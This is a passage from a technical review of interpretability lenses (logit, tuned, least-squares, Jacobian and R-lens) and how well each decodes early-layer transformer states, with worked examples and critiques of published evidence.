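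This is good evidence that a state can hold a number in a form that the digit scores don't reflect, but we can infer little from it about W_U as a whole. The paper describes the similarities as indistinguishable from those of random directions, and in a space with 4,096 coordinates almost any direction is nearly orthogonal to any nine rows. The count directions could still affect the scores of other tokens. The mismatch also isn't specific to early layers, because the probes worked just as well at layer 35, the last layer, while the model still answered wrongly.

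A better test of the general claim would use the singular directions of W_U at every layer, including the first few. The first step is to calculate what share of the states' variance lies in the 5% of directions with the lowest gain. This share would be about 5% if the states were arranged randomly, and the final layer provides a second comparison. The next step is to train one probe to predict the next token from only the low-gain part of each state, and another to predict it from the rest. If the low-gain probe does much better in early layers, W_U is missing information because of its low gain, but if the other probe does just as well, low gain is not the explanation.

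### Evidence that layers remain similar

The residual connection should limit how far the directions can turn. *Tracing Representation Progression* (2025) tests this by comparing two measures of similarity between layers. One is the cosine similarity between an input's states at two layers, after subtracting each layer's mean. The other, centered kernel alignment (CKA), compares the pattern of similarities among many inputs at one layer with the pattern at another.

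Rotating all the states at one layer would change their cosine similarity to states at other layers but not CKA, because a rotation preserves the similarities among inputs. If later layers held the same content in rotated form, CKA would stay high while cosine similarity fell. In DeiT-S, a small image classifier, the two measures followed the same trend. The paper concludes that there is little or no rotation between layers.

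The paper also found that similarity rises as layers get closer together. It offers a proof, which assumes that weight decay makes a trained network move its states along the shortest path from input to output. This assumption resembles nostalgebraist's argument that weight decay favours many small changes. The paper acknowledges that real networks may not satisfy it exactly.

In the model trained on the large ImageNet dataset, however, the states of distant layers were almost orthogonal. This can happen even when neighbouring layers are very similar, because small changes accumulate. If every layer's state had a cosine similarity of 0.95 with the next, and each change went in a new direction, the similarity after 40 layers would be only about 0.13. The agreement between the measures suggests that distant layers differ mainly in content. But most of the evidence comes from vision models,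 which don't have to turn a description of one token into a prediction of the next.

Early exits are another argument against drift. If a model can stop partway and use its normal output layer, its intermediate states must be readable in the final basis. *Tracing Representation Progression* shows that this works when training encourages it. During training, the same output layer is applied at every depth and the errors are added up, with more weight on later layers. On ImageNet, stopping early when the model's confidence was high made it 1.36 times as fast but reduced accuracy from 80.3% to 78.0%. Fine-tuning GPT-2 this way also made its intermediate predictions more accurate.

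With standard training, most images went through to the last layer before the classifier was confident enough to stop. The early-exit results therefore show that a transformer's states can be readable at every layer, but they don't show that ordinary training makes them so.

### Geometric accounts of how states change with depth

Some of what looks like drift is simply a change of subject. To track the shift from the current token to the next one, Lys and colleagues projected each state onto the line between the embeddings of those two tokens. With e_in for the current token's embedding and e_out for the next one's, a scale of this kind is

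position = (h − e_in) · (e_out − e_in) / |e_out − e_in|²

so that 0 corresponds to the current token and 1 to the next. The shift they found would happen even if every token kept exactly the same direction at every layer, because the state comes to represent a different token. But it can't account for the middle layers of Gemma-2-2B, where many readouts match neither token.

To locate the mismatch with W_U in more detail, Lombardo and colleagues trained a tuned lens for every layer of their eight models. They wrote each lens's matrix as I + A_l, where I is the identity matrix and A_l is the correction. The singular vectors of A_l with the largest singular values give the directions in which the lens corrects the state most. They compared these directions between neighbouring layers on a scale from 0 for orthogonal sets to 1 for identical ones.

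On average, the similarity rose over the first 20% of the layers, stayed nearly level for the next 59% and fell over the last 21%. Lombardo and colleagues interpret these as three phases, in which early layers introduce several candidate tokens, middle layers gradually favour one, and late layers encode it in a form that W_U can decode. In larger models, most of the extra layers belong to the middle phase.

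The gap between the lenses was large until the end. In the first phase, the plain logit lens ranked the model's final token first at about 1% of positions, while the trained lens did so at roughly 20–35%. In the middle phase, the logit lens reached 3–10% and the trained lens rose to about 56%. The logit lens improved substantially only in the last phase, to 30–50%. This supports the idea that many early and middle layers contain predictions that W_U can't decode directly.

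It is less clear how much the earliest layers encode about the model's prediction. Gupta and colleagues found that very common tokens dominate early tuned-lens predictions, so some of the 20–35% may come from guesses that need little context. The evidence for the phases is also correlational and doesn't include experiments that change the states. The directions a lens corrects most do not necessarily carry the prediction, because the lens may be suppressing something irrelevant there.

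In the long middle phase, the corrections barely change from one layer to the next, yet the logit lens still recovers almost nothing. The mismatch with the final layer is large but stable, so a comparison of neighbouring layers would make it look small. Measuring drift therefore requires comparing early and middle states with the final layer as well as with each other.

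## How far a trained map for each layer helps

The mismatch between hidden states and W_U can stay large through many layers, so one remedy is to learn a separate correction for each layer, as the tuned lens does. This makes the decoded tokens more readable in most early layers. But the training also favours plausible tokens when a state contains little information about the next token, so readable output doesn't prove that the layer contained a prediction.

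### What the offset and the matrix can correct

Belrose and colleagues build the correction in two steps. First, they add a learned vector b_l to every state at layer l:

OffsetLens_l(h) = LogitLens(h + b_l)

The offset stands in for the average of the missing updates. They then also multiply the state by a learned matrix A_l:

TunedLens_l(h) = LogitLens(A_l h + b_l)

Together, A_l and b_l form the layer's translator.

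To see what each step adds, take two tokens with unembedding rows (1, 0) for A and (0, 1) for B, and ignore normalization. The model ends up certain of A half the time and of B the other half. An early layer represents A as (3, 1) and B as (4, 0). The average loss, in bits, depends on how much probability the lens gives the right token:

logit lens: returns A both times, loss = 2.99

offset of (−3, 0): returns B for A and A for B, loss = 1.89

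coordinates swapped, then offset of (0, −3): right both times, loss = 0.45

This offset achieves the lowest loss of any offset by making the lens less confident, although assigning the tokens equal probability would give a loss of only 1 bit. It gets both tokens wrong, whereas the logit lens got one right, so a lower loss doesn't guarantee better top tokens.

The two parts correct different causes of failure:

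| Cause | Offset | Matrix |
|---|---|---|
| The average state has moved | Corrects it | Not needed |
| A rogue dimension has nearly the same large value everywhere | Cancels it | Can shrink it |
| A massive activation appears at a few tokens | Can't correct it without spoiling other positions | Can shrink that coordinate |
| A feature's direction has turned | No effect | Turns it back |
| W_U barely reads the information | No effect | Amplifies it |
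| The state still encodes the input token | No effect | Can replace the token with those that usually follow it |
| The model hasn't computed the content | Can't supply it | Can't supply it |

Correcting for the input token can be misleading. At layer 0, the model has only looked up an embedding, but the translator's matrix can map each token to those that usually follow it. Any reasonable next-token guess at that layer therefore comes from the translator. However, the translator works on one state at a time, so it can't bring in information from other positions.

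### How to train a translator

Training keeps the model fixed and adjusts A_l and b_l to minimise the average KL divergence between the model's final distribution and the lens output. Belrose and colleagues use the model's distribution as the target, rather than the actual next token, so that training doesn't reward the lens for learning more than the model has learned. A translator can still learn its own mapping from the input token to a prediction.

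Each translator starts as the identity map, so before training it gives the same output as the plain logit lens. Training takes 250 steps of 262,144 tokens each, or about 65 million tokens. Belrose and colleagues report that training a full set of translators takes less than an hour on a machine with eight A40 GPUs. In the largest GPT-2, each translator has about 2.6 million parameters, while a new unembedding matrix would have 80 million per layer. Belrose and colleagues also found that new unembedding matrices needed considerably more training and often made worse predictions.

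A fine-tuned model may not need new translators. Belrose and colleagues applied translators trained on LLaMA 13B to Vicuna 13B, a chat model fine-tuned from it. The divergence from the final output was at most 0.3 bits per byte higher than with translators trained on Vicuna when they tested general text, and they found no significant difference on conversations.

### Early-layer results for Pythia, GPT-Neo and BLOOM

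The tuned lens had lower perplexity than the logit lens in all the model families that Belrose and colleagues tested. In the Pythia models and the related GPT-NeoX-20B, its perplexity was lower at every layer and varied less from model to model. In BLOOM-560M, it did better whether or not both lenses kept the model's last layer, so training adds a benefit beyond that of keeping the last layer. In GPT-Neo-2.7B, it gave interpretable predictions before layer 21, where the extended logit lens gave none, and it greatly reduced that lens's bias of 4 to 5 bits. The paper plots the early-layer perplexities but doesn't give exact values.

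The reduction in bias is weaker evidence than the reduction in perplexity, because training enforces much of it. Ignoring normalization, the gradient of the loss with respect to the offset is

W_Uᵀ (q̄ − p̄)

where q̄ is the lens's average output and p̄ is the model's average final distribution. Training pushes this difference towards zero whether or not the lens can tell one position from another.

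A different experiment provides better evidence that the tuned lens finds real content. Belrose and colleagues gave BLOOM-560M and two GPT-Neo models classification tasks with incorrect worked examples in the prompt. The lens's accuracy peaked at an early layer and fell to chance by the final layer. Guessing the same answer every time could not produce that peak, so the early layer must have contained information about the task.

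They also measured how many layers Pythia 12B needed before its top answer stopped changing. If this depth reflects difficulty, it should be greater for examples whose answers the model settled on later in training. With the tuned lens, the correlation between depth and settling time was positive on all eleven reported tasks, ranging from 0.16 to 0.66. With the logit lens, it was lower on eight tasks and negative on two. This suggests that the sequence of tuned readouts is meaningful, though the test doesn't isolate the earliest layers.

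### Newer models and image inputs

Recent results are more mixed. *Predicting Where Steering Vectors Succeed* (2026) used both lenses to choose a layer for steering (adding a vector to the residual stream to change the model's output). In Gemma-2-2B, the tuned lens raised the readout score for geography questions at layer 22 from 0.26 to 0.70. But choosing with the logit lens gave the best steering layer, or one nearly as good, for four of five task types, while choosing with the tuned lens did so only for geography. For analogies, using the tuned lens led to layer 21 instead of 24, and steering at layer 21 had only 8% of the best possible effect.

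According to the paper, the logit lens measures exactly what steering uses. The tuned lens can find an answer in directions that W_U doesn't convert into a score for that answer. This helps detect content, but not find where that content already affects the scores.

A translator can also hide a decoding error. At the final layer of a Qwen model, the same paper reports a score of 0.002 for the logit lens and 0.576 for the tuned lens. The logit lens should match the model's output exactly there, so the near-zero score may come from an error, such as normalizing twice, that the translator learned to undo.

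On images, the tuned lens mostly made readouts worse. *LatentLens* tested it on four combinations of a language model and an image encoder. The share of interpretable readouts rose by 1.8 percentage points in one combination and fell in the other three. With OLMo-7B and the CLIP encoder, it fell from 34.3% to 25.2%. Early layers improved in that combination, but layers 24 to 31 lost 31 to 44 points. This may be because the translator is trained to match the model's final output, which need not describe the image at an image position.

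### Fitting later states instead of output distributions

Yom Din, Karidi and colleagues (2023), in *Jump to Conclusions*, developed a similar correction at about the same time. Their map is a matrix without an offset, and they fit it by least squares to make the early state resemble the final one:

minimise the average of |A_l h_l − h_L|²

Fitting these maps takes much less computation than training on output distributions. The fit used one random position from each of 9,000 Wikipedia sentences. For the 48-layer GPT-2, the top token from the lens with trained maps matched the model's at 28–45% of positions in early layers. This lens beat the plain lens by more than 20 percentage points in most layers. For a 24-layer GPT-2, agreement fell by a relative 5.5% when the maps were fitted on news and tested on Wikipedia, and by a relative 8% in the reverse case.

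Early layers scored 62–82% when a readout counted as correct if its top token was among the model's ten most likely tokens. This test is lenient for common words, which are often in the model's top ten.

The BERT results are more informative because a mask token replaced the word at each tested position, so no information about the original word could remain in the state. At the input layer, the states differed only in position, so a map could do little better than a fixed guess. From layer 3 of 24, the map's agreement exceeded 25%, which suggests that early layers had already gathered useful context. The plain lens's agreement was close to zero throughout the first ten layers.

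For example, given "aldridge had shoulder surgery in [MASK]", the fitted map's top five predictions at layer 4 were "time", "it", "her", "them" and "work". These are readable but common words that don't indicate a date. At layer 12, the top five were the years from 2006 to 2010, and BERT's final answer was "september".

A linear map can also miss information that is present in the hidden state. In a 24-layer GPT-2, Yom Din and colleagues replaced attention in the remaining layers with linear maps that used only the current position, but ran the feed-forward networks normally. From about layer 7, this matched the model's predictions better than a single linear map to the final layer. This method used no new context from other positions, so the state must have held information that the single map didn't extract.

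Neither team had compared the two methods when their papers appeared. Comparing the published scores wouldn't be fair, because the tuned lens was trained on thousands of times as many positions as the other method.

### How much of the gain comes from the offset

We would need results for the offset alone to separate its effect from that of the translator's matrix. Belrose and colleagues define an offset-only lens, but their main results compare only the logit lens and the full tuned lens. The results of Yom Din and colleagues don't separate the two effects either, because a matrix can have the same effect as an offset. If one coordinate equals 40 in every state, adding b/40 to that coordinate's column of the matrix adds the vector b to every output.

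*Normalized Narrow Jump To Conclusions* (Seshadri, 2024) comes closest to testing this. Seshadri forced the linear map through a narrow bottleneck, only 16 wide for GPT-2's 1,600 coordinates. He tested this map alone and with batch normalization applied first, which centres and rescales each coordinate using averages over many examples. The map alone collapsed in GPT-2, but the normalized version gave steady results in GPT-2, Phi-3-mini and Llama-2-7B. It beat the plain lens through at least the first half of each model, though full matrices did better still.

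After training, batch normalization is a fixed affine map. The matrix could absorb its rescaling, so it adds only an offset to what the lens can represent. This suggests that centring is important in GPT-2, but batch normalization also makes training easier, and the experiment doesn't separate the two effects.

A lens that always returned the same common token would also agree with the model equally often at every layer, which could explain the steady results. Seshadri compares the narrow maps with the plain lens and with full matrices, but not with a constant guess.

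For a cleaner test, we could first subtract each layer's mean state, so that the matrix can't act as an offset. We could then train three lenses on the centred states: one with only an offset, one with only a matrix and one with both. If the offset alone closes most of the gap, a shift in the average state was the main problem.

### What the lens returns when a state says little

Suppose that a state is unrelated to the model's final prediction. The best the lens can do is return the same distribution q everywhere. If p_t is the final distribution at position t and p̄ is the average of these distributions, the training loss splits into two parts:

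average of KL(p_t ‖ q) = average of KL(p_t ‖ p̄) + KL(p̄ ‖ q)

The first part doesn't depend on q, and the second is zero when q = p̄. The best constant output is therefore the average final distribution, which ranks common tokens highest.

A lens can have the right average probabilities and still greatly over-represent common tokens among its top predictions. Suppose the model is certain of "the" at 10% of positions and of each of 90 other tokens at 1% of positions. If a lens gives the same output at every position, the best it can do is to give "the" a probability of 10%, which matches the final layer's average. But "the" is then its top prediction at every position, when it should be at only 10% of them.

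The remaining loss in this example is 6.3 bits, which a real lens has to beat. In general, this loss equals the entropy of p̄ minus the average entropy of the model's predictions. It provides a baseline for the input-layer losses that Lopardo and colleagues found in OLMo-1B, 7.0 bits untied and 9.2 tied. If p̄ had an entropy of 10 bits and the model's predictions averaged 3.5 bits (invented figures), a constant guess would have a loss of 6.5 bits. Both lenses would then be worse than a constant guess, and the gap between them might only reflect how far training had progressed.

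If a state identifies only the current token, the lens's best output at "chord" is the average of the model's final distributions over all the positions where "chord" appears. A lens shows that the state contains context only if it beats this stricter baseline.

Least-squares maps also fall back on common tokens, perhaps more strongly. A map with an offset can output a constant, and the constant that minimizes squared error is the mean final state. If we ignore normalization, decoding that state gives the geometric mean of the final distributions, rescaled to sum to one. Suppose that "the" has a probability of 0.3 in two contexts, while "cat" has 0.69 and "dog" 0.01 in the first context, and these two values are swapped in the second. The ordinary average gives "the" 0.30 and the others 0.35 each. The geometric mean favours tokens that are moderately likely in every context, so it gives "the"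 0.64 and the others 0.18 each.

### The dispute over frequent early predictions

Gupta and colleagues regard the frequent tokens in early tuned-lens readouts as real guesses that the model makes before it has gathered much context. Another explanation is that the early state contains no such guess, and the translator outputs common tokens whenever it can't extract anything better.

Gupta and colleagues give three reasons to reject a bias in the lens as the source of the frequent tokens. The first is that these tokens dominate only the early layers, even though every layer's translator trains on the same loss. This rules out a bias that affects all layers equally, but not the rival explanation, which also predicts frequent tokens only where the translator extracts little.

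They also found that in Pythia-6.9B, the tuned lens gave tokens about the same average probability as the final layer did, even in early layers, while the logit lens gave frequent tokens far too little. They conclude that the tuned lens doesn't add extra probability to frequent tokens. That is correct, but a lens that returned the final layer's average distribution, p̄, at every position would pass the same test.

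The strongest control cut the contribution of "the" to the training loss a thousandfold. This token makes up 4–5% of the text, so the best constant output under the altered loss would give it a probability of only about 0.005%. It was still the second most common top prediction in the early layers of Pythia-6.9B. This is good evidence that the translator does not learn a fallback separately for each token.

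However, frequent tokens may share a direction. *The Direction of Ignorance* (Liu, Arora and colleagues, 2026) identified one direction in the unembedding matrix whose scores closely reproduce the whole distribution of token frequencies. This used only model weights and token counts, and held in Llama, Qwen, Gemma and Pythia models with 0.4 to 405 billion parameters. A translator that learns to favour ",", "of" and "and" by moving states along this direction would also raise "the", even if "the" had little weight in its training. Reducing the weight of all the frequent tokens together would be a better control.

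Liu and colleagues also found some evidence that the guesses are real. They measured how far the model's final states point in the frequency direction across 200 Wikipedia passages. This component was large at the start of a passage and shrank as context accumulated. It stayed large when they shuffled the tokens, and rose again where they spliced in a second article. So models fall back on token frequencies when the context provides little information. But these measurements come from the final layer, so they don't show that an early layer has already produced such a guess.

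Results from the plain logit lens give a reason to doubt that early layers guess frequent tokens. If early states already pointed in the frequency direction that W_U reads, the logit lens should return common tokens. Gupta and colleagues found that most of its top predictions in early layers came from outside the 1,000 most frequent tokens. They attribute this to the lens's failure to decode early layers. They may be right, but then any frequency guess in those layers must be in a different form from the one the final layer uses.

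We can check what the translator contributes by splitting its output in two, with μ_l as the layer's mean state:

A_l h + b_l = (A_l μ_l + b_l) + A_l (h − μ_l)

The first part is the same at every position. If decoding it alone gives the usual frequent tokens, and adding the second part rarely changes the top token, the readout contains almost no information about the particular text. This still wouldn't show whether the model has written a constant guess by that layer or adds it later, because the translator can produce the same output in both cases.

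The early readouts probably aren't completely constant, though. In Pythia-6.9B, when the first layer's top prediction is one of the ten most frequent tokens, it matches the model's final prediction about 20% of the time. A readout that ignored the text could match that often only if a single token made up at least 20% of the final predictions. Otherwise, the early readout must use some information about the text, possibly just the current token, since "the" is a good guess after "of".

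Gupta and colleagues also report that determiners such as "the" first rank top at around layer 5 in Pythia-6.9B and Llama-3-8B, while nouns, verbs and adjectives do so closer to layer 20. They conclude that easier tokens need fewer layers. But the same fallback could contribute to the early result for determiners, because a lens that returned "the" everywhere would appear to predict every final "the" from the first layer. It would help to report how often the lens returns a determiner when the model's final prediction is something else.

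Artificial text can remove some of this ambiguity. *Large Language Models Develop Belief State Geometry In-Context* (2026) uses sequences from hidden Markov models, random processes whose next-token probabilities can be calculated exactly. It measures how far the tuned lens's output is from those probabilities at each layer of Qwen 3.5, Llama 3 and Gemma 4 models. We can also calculate the exact losses of a constant guess and of a guess based only on the current token for these sequences. An early readout that has a lower loss than both must use context, whichever tokens it ranks first.

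## How far averaged derivatives help

A trained translator can supply plausible tokens that a state doesn't contain, because training rewards it for matching the model's output. The Jacobian lens, or J-lens, measures how the later layers respond to small changes in a state and uses the average response as its correction, so it isn't trained to match the output. Gurnee, Sofroniew and colleagues introduced it in July 2026 in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, a study of Anthropic's Claude models. In the middle layers, the J-lens often shows content that the logit lens misses. But in roughly the first third of the model, its readouts are mostly noise, like those of the logit lens. A modified version, the R-lens, is meant to fix this.

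### From one derivative to a lens

A nudge to one coordinate of the state h_(l,t), at position t in layer l, passes through the remaining layers and changes the final state at position t and, through attention, at later positions. The Jacobian ∂h_(L,t′)/∂h_(l,t) is the matrix of changes in the final state at position t′ per unit of nudge. It has one column for each coordinate of h_(l,t) and one row for each coordinate of h_(L,t′).

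A single Jacobian depends on its context. Strengthening "France" in a state has one effect in a sentence about capitals and another in a recipe. Gurnee and colleagues want the effects that hold in general, so they average over 1,000 texts of 128 tokens each, over every position t, and over every present or later position t′:

J_l = average of ∂h_(L,t′) / ∂h_(l,t) over texts, t and t′ ≥ t

JacobianLens(h_l) = W_U norm(J_l h_l)

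If J_l is the identity matrix, this readout is the logit lens. Computing J_l takes one backward pass per coordinate for each text, and each pass covers all the layers. After that, a readout needs only one extra matrix multiplication. For Claude Sonnet 4.5, J_l is the averaged derivative of the state just before the last layer, because including that layer sometimes adds noise.

Because the average includes later positions, the J-lens, unlike the other lenses, estimates what a state disposes the model to output at some point, not necessarily as the next token. In one experiment, the model had to concentrate on citrus fruits while copying "The old painting hung crookedly on the wall". At "ook", the next token is "edly", but the J-lens ranks "orange" first across a range of layers, which would count as an error in next-token prediction. It switches to "edly" only in the last few layers.

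### What an average derivative can correct

The J-lens should repair the faults shown in the two-token examples of drift. If an early layer stores A and B in swapped coordinates, the later layers must swap them back, so J_l contains the swap and the readout is correct. If the information lies in a direction that W_U barely reads, and the later layers amplify that direction a hundredfold, J_l contains the factor of 100.

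A shift in the average state is different. If the later layers subtract a constant (0, 3) from every state, the derivative doesn't register it, because adding or subtracting a constant doesn't change how the output responds to a nudge. J_l is then the identity, and the lens returns B for both tokens, just as the logit lens does. For the current position, a full first-order approximation would be

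h_L ≈ μ_L + J_l (h_l − μ_l)

where μ_l and μ_L are the mean states. The J-lens keeps only J_l h_l and drops μ_L − J_l μ_l, which is the same for every input. It can therefore return the same few tokens everywhere for one of the same reasons as the logit lens.

Averaging can also cancel real effects. If a feature raises the score of "into" by 1 in half of all contexts and lowers it by 1 in the other half, its average derivative is zero, so the lens can't show it even though it matters in every context. *Reading Fine-Tuning Diffs Through Lenses* (2026) cites evidence that the J-lens favours directions whose effects stay consistent across positions and contexts. It also warns that the average mixes positions where the model does very different things, and that the Jacobians at some positions are noisy or point to tokens the state doesn't represent. Cancellation is likely to be worst in early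 layers, where more of the model lies between the nudge and the output.

The least-squares maps of Yom Din and colleagues look like a very different correction, but the two are close relatives. For a Gaussian variable x with covariance Σ and a smooth function g, Stein's lemma states that

average of ∇g(x) = Σ⁻¹ × average of g(x)(x − μ)

The right-hand side is the slope of the best least-squares fit. If states were Gaussian and the final state depended only on h_l, averaging derivatives and fitting a line would therefore give the same matrix. *Short Horizons and Sparse Concepts* (2026) uses this kind of argument to relate the J-lens to the best linear readout, and works out how non-Gaussian states and nonlinear layers make the two differ.

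The two methods differ most usefully because real final states also depend on other positions. Suppose an earlier word sets the topic of a text, and a later layer copies the topic to the position of "chord". The state at "chord" correlates with the topic even before the copying, so a regression would read the topic from it. The derivative holds the other positions fixed, so it shows no effect. A J-lens readout is therefore less likely to include information that the model copies from another position in a later layer.

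### Early-layer statistics

Gurnee and colleagues measured the J-lens at 25 evenly spaced layers of Claude Sonnet 4.5, numbered from 0 to 100 by depth. Several measurements change at around layer 38. Before that, the lens's top tokens almost never match the model's next token, and its top token persists across neighbouring positions hardly more than it would if the positions were shuffled.

The excess kurtosis of the scores is near zero in the same layers. This statistic measures how far a distribution has heavier tails than a Gaussian one:

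excess kurtosis = average of [(score − mean) / standard deviation]⁴ − 3

If each token's score were the sum of many small, unrelated contributions, the scores would be roughly Gaussian and the result would be zero. Gurnee and colleagues conclude that the readouts have essentially no meaningful content at these depths.

That claim is a little stronger than excess kurtosis can support, because a single token barely changes the statistic. In a list of 100,000 random Gaussian scores, the highest is typically about 4.4 standard deviations above the mean. A token at 6 standard deviations would clearly lead the list but raise the excess kurtosis by only about 0.01. A value near zero therefore rules out readouts in which many tokens stand out, as happens when a concept raises the scores of many related words, but it leaves open the possibility of one correct token at the top. The rank of a known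 target is a better test for that.

The most informative early statistic concerns the rows of W_U J_l, called J-lens vectors, one for each token. In the early layers, these vectors lie mostly in a small subspace of the residual stream. If that subspace had only one dimension, J_l h would equal (w · h) a for fixed vectors w and a. RMSNorm would then remove the size of w · h and leave only its sign, so the lens could return just two lists of tokens, one the reverse of the other. A few more dimensions allow more lists, but any two states that differ only outside the subspace still get the same one. Counting the distinct top tokens would show how severe this is in a given model.

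Gurnee and colleagues also used centered kernel alignment to compare the arrangement of the vectors between layers, and found an early block covering about the first third of the layers, a long middle block and a short late one. They caution that sampling only 25 layers makes the boundaries look sharper than they are, and that the change is more gradual in some models.

Because all these measurements come from the lens itself, Gurnee and colleagues give two possible explanations for them. Either the lens misses content that is there, or the early layers hold nothing that the model could put into words and that a linear method could read. The first is plausible because J_l has to summarize the whole distance to the final layer, which is greatest for the early layers. The second is plausible because these layers are still building a description of the input. The block structure is consistent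 with both. An experiment with mixed input embeddings gives some independent evidence that the boundary matters to the model's computation, but it doesn't establish what the layers before the boundary contain.

### How it compares with the logit and tuned lenses

In one test prompt, the model must name the colour of the fourth planet from the Sun. The J-lens shows "color", then "Mars", then "red" as depth increases. The logit lens also shows "Mars" and "red", but below layer 58 it returns fragments such as "vah" and "valea". The tuned lens returns "red" from layer 38 onward and ranks "Mars" lower. Before the middle layers, the J-lens and the logit lens give similar, noisy results.

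Gurnee and colleagues wrote six sets of prompts in which the model has to infer a known concept that appears in neither the prompt nor the next token. A lens succeeds at k if that concept is among its top k tokens. The J-lens did best on all six sets. It beat the logit lens modestly on two-step factual questions and passages that evoke an unnamed concept, and substantially on multilingual prompts, arithmetic, rhymes and misspelled words. The tuned lens came last overall.

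This score is weak evidence about early layers, because it counts a success at any depth. A lens that found "Mars" only at layer 60 would score as well as one that found it at layer 10.

The order reverses when the test is agreement with the model's next-token distribution. The tuned lens is best at every depth, as its training would suggest, and the J-lens is worst, diverging from the model's output more than even the logit lens through most of the network. Gurnee and colleagues regard this as a feature, because they didn't design the lens to anticipate the output. The missing constant may also contribute, since a lens that leaves out the average of the later updates should predict the output badly, whatever else it captures.

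In the same appendix, Gurnee and colleagues report that the tuned lens's matrix is close to the identity in the first third of Sonnet 4.5. When they removed the offset, the tuned lens's readouts became nearly the same as the logit lens's, so in this one model the offset accounts for almost all of the early improvement. They infer that the tuned lens ignores its input at these depths, which is slightly too strong. The offset is the same for every input, but it is added to the state, so the readout still varies with the input unless the offset is much larger than the differences between states.

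### Three changes to the backward pass

The R-lens, which appeared in August 2026, starts from the first of the two explanations. Its developers suspected that errors build up as the derivative passes backward through every later layer to produce J_l. They kept the forward pass and the J-lens recipe but changed how the derivative passes through three operations. The changes come from layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP), a method that divides a network's output among its inputs.

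The first rule treats the denominator in each layer's normalization as a constant. For example, the state (3, 4) has a root mean square of about 3.54, so RMSNorm with a gain of one outputs (0.85, 1.13). Doubling the state also doubles the denominator, so the output doesn't change. The ordinary derivative is therefore zero in the direction of the state, and multiplying it by the state gives (0, 0). With a fixed denominator, the same multiplication gives the true output, (0.85, 1.13).

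An averaged Jacobian doesn't lose this much, because normalization removes only each state's own direction and the residual connection bypasses it. The loss is greatest along directions that many states share. For a rogue dimension, this loss may be useful. If a coordinate makes up 90% of a state's squared length, the ordinary derivative passes on only a tenth of a small change to that coordinate. Fixing the denominator removes this reduction, so it is worth checking whether the same large coordinates dominate an R-lens readout.

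The second rule makes the activation function linear. SiLU multiplies its input z by σ(z), a number between 0 and 1 that grows with z. The rule holds σ(z) fixed and uses it as the slope. At z = −2, SiLU outputs −0.24. Its ordinary slope there is −0.09, and multiplying that by −2 gives +0.18, which has the wrong sign. The rule's slope is σ(−2), or 0.12, and multiplying that by −2 gives the correct output, −0.24.

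The third rule concerns the gate in the feed-forward network, where the model multiplies two signals. If one is 3 and the other is 2, their product is 6. The ordinary derivative gives each signal a credit of 3 × 2 = 6, for a total of 12. The rule halves both credits so that they add up to 6.

With each rule, multiplying the altered derivative by the input gives the operation's actual output. In *Large Language Models are Locally Linear Mappings*, Golden (2025) used this idea to alter the gradient computation in several open models, including Llama 3, Gemma 3 and Qwen 3, and obtained Jacobians that reproduce the model's prediction almost exactly. But each Jacobian applies to only one input. The R-lens leaves attention unmodified and averages over many texts, so that accuracy doesn't carry over to it.

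The third rule also involves an arbitrary choice. Grouping a product of three signals as (a × b) × c gives half the credit to c, while grouping it as a × (b × c) gives half to a, although the result is the same. *When LRP Diverges from Leave-One-Out in Transformers* (You, Zeng and colleagues) proves that a related family of rules for products has this flaw, and confirms it in linear attention layers. An even split is a reasonable convention for a gate, but the function doesn't require it.

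### What the R-lens recovers

The R-lens developers tested five kinds of prompt: two-step questions, multilingual prompts, passages that evoke an unnamed concept, misspelled words and the first lines of rhyming couplets. For the two-step and multilingual prompts, they kept only questions that the model answered correctly. At each layer, they checked whether the expected concept was among the top ten tokens at a chosen position. They averaged this pass@10 score over the layers and prompt types. The average rewards a lens for finding a concept early, unlike the score that counts a success at any depth.

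The models included several from the Qwen3.5 and Qwen3.6 families and DeepSeek-V4-Flash. Mixture-of-experts models, such as DeepSeek-V4-Flash, send each token through only some of their feed-forward networks. The R-lens beat the J-lens over both the first half of the layers and all of them in every model except the smallest dense model and the smallest mixture-of-experts model, where it had no advantage. The gap grew with model size and was largest for DeepSeek-V4-Flash, which has 284 billion parameters.

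Some individual differences are large:

| Token | Expected concept | R-lens | J-lens |
|---|---|---|---|
| "sushi" | "Japan" | Layer 2 | Layer 14 |
| "Jordan", after "Michael" | "basketball" | Layer 4 | Layer 20 |
| "aganst" | "against" | First at layer 4 | Never at that position |
| "Verona" | "Italy" | First at about layer 5 | Ranked below 1,000 |

Early readouts also contained far fewer incoherent tokens, such as "euw" and "zinho". Many of the other tokens were simple but sensible, such as "fifth" at the position of "fourth".

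The misspelling is better evidence of processing than the sushi example. At layer 2, the state at "sushi" still mostly describes that token, and sushi is Japanese in any context. The R-lens could return "Japan" merely because the embedding of "sushi" resembles those of other Japanese things. To check, we could decode the embedding of "sushi" alone with the layer 2 matrix. If that also gives "Japan", the readout reflects a fixed association and not a step in answering the question. In the misspelling example, a tokenizer is unlikely to store "aganst" as one token, so the model probably had to combine its pieces first, and layer 4 is about when other models do this.

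The R-lens's advantage over the J-lens may come partly from the small amount of data used to fit them. According to *J-lens / R-lens / Template-lens artifacts*, the developers fitted both lenses on 25 texts and skipped the first four positions of each text. Gurnee and colleagues found that ten texts were enough for the J-lens to beat the logit and tuned lenses, but they used the score that counts success at any layer. If the ordinary derivative is noisier in early layers, the J-lens may need many more texts there than the R-lens does. Fitting both the J-lens and the R-lens on 1,000 texts would show whether the gap remains.

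The R-lens for DeepSeek-V4-Flash multiplies the contribution of one feed-forward network, which processes every token, by a constant. The developers tried several values, and *DeepSeek-V4-Flash — early-lens & J-lens artifacts* lists 4 as the best. The J-lens has no such constant to tune. If the developers used the same prompts to choose the constant and to compare the lenses, the largest reported advantage is somewhat too large.

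*U-Space* (2026), an independent study of how models represent uncertainty, compared J- and R-lenses that the R-lens developers had fitted on identical data. On the study's measure of uncertainty, the R-lens was no better in early layers, and the two lenses' curves across depth were strongly correlated. This doesn't contradict the results for "Japan" or "against". Uncertainty about an answer probably takes many layers to form, and a better lens can't recover it from layers where it hasn't formed.

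### The GPT-2 replication

In an independent replication on 60 new prompts, the J-lens did much worse than the logit lens on GPT-2, measured by the median rank each gave to the model's own top next token. In the smallest GPT-2, with 124 million parameters, the J-lens did worse at all 11 layers tested. Its median rank was in the thousands in early layers, while the logit lens's stayed between 1 and 43. In the 355-million-parameter version, the J-lens did worse at 22 of 23 layers and effectively tied at layer 0, where the reported ranks were 221 and 220.

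A programming error is an unlikely cause. The code gave exactly the same output as the logit lens when J_l was set to the identity. Its derivatives also matched the effect of actual small nudges to within about one part in a million.

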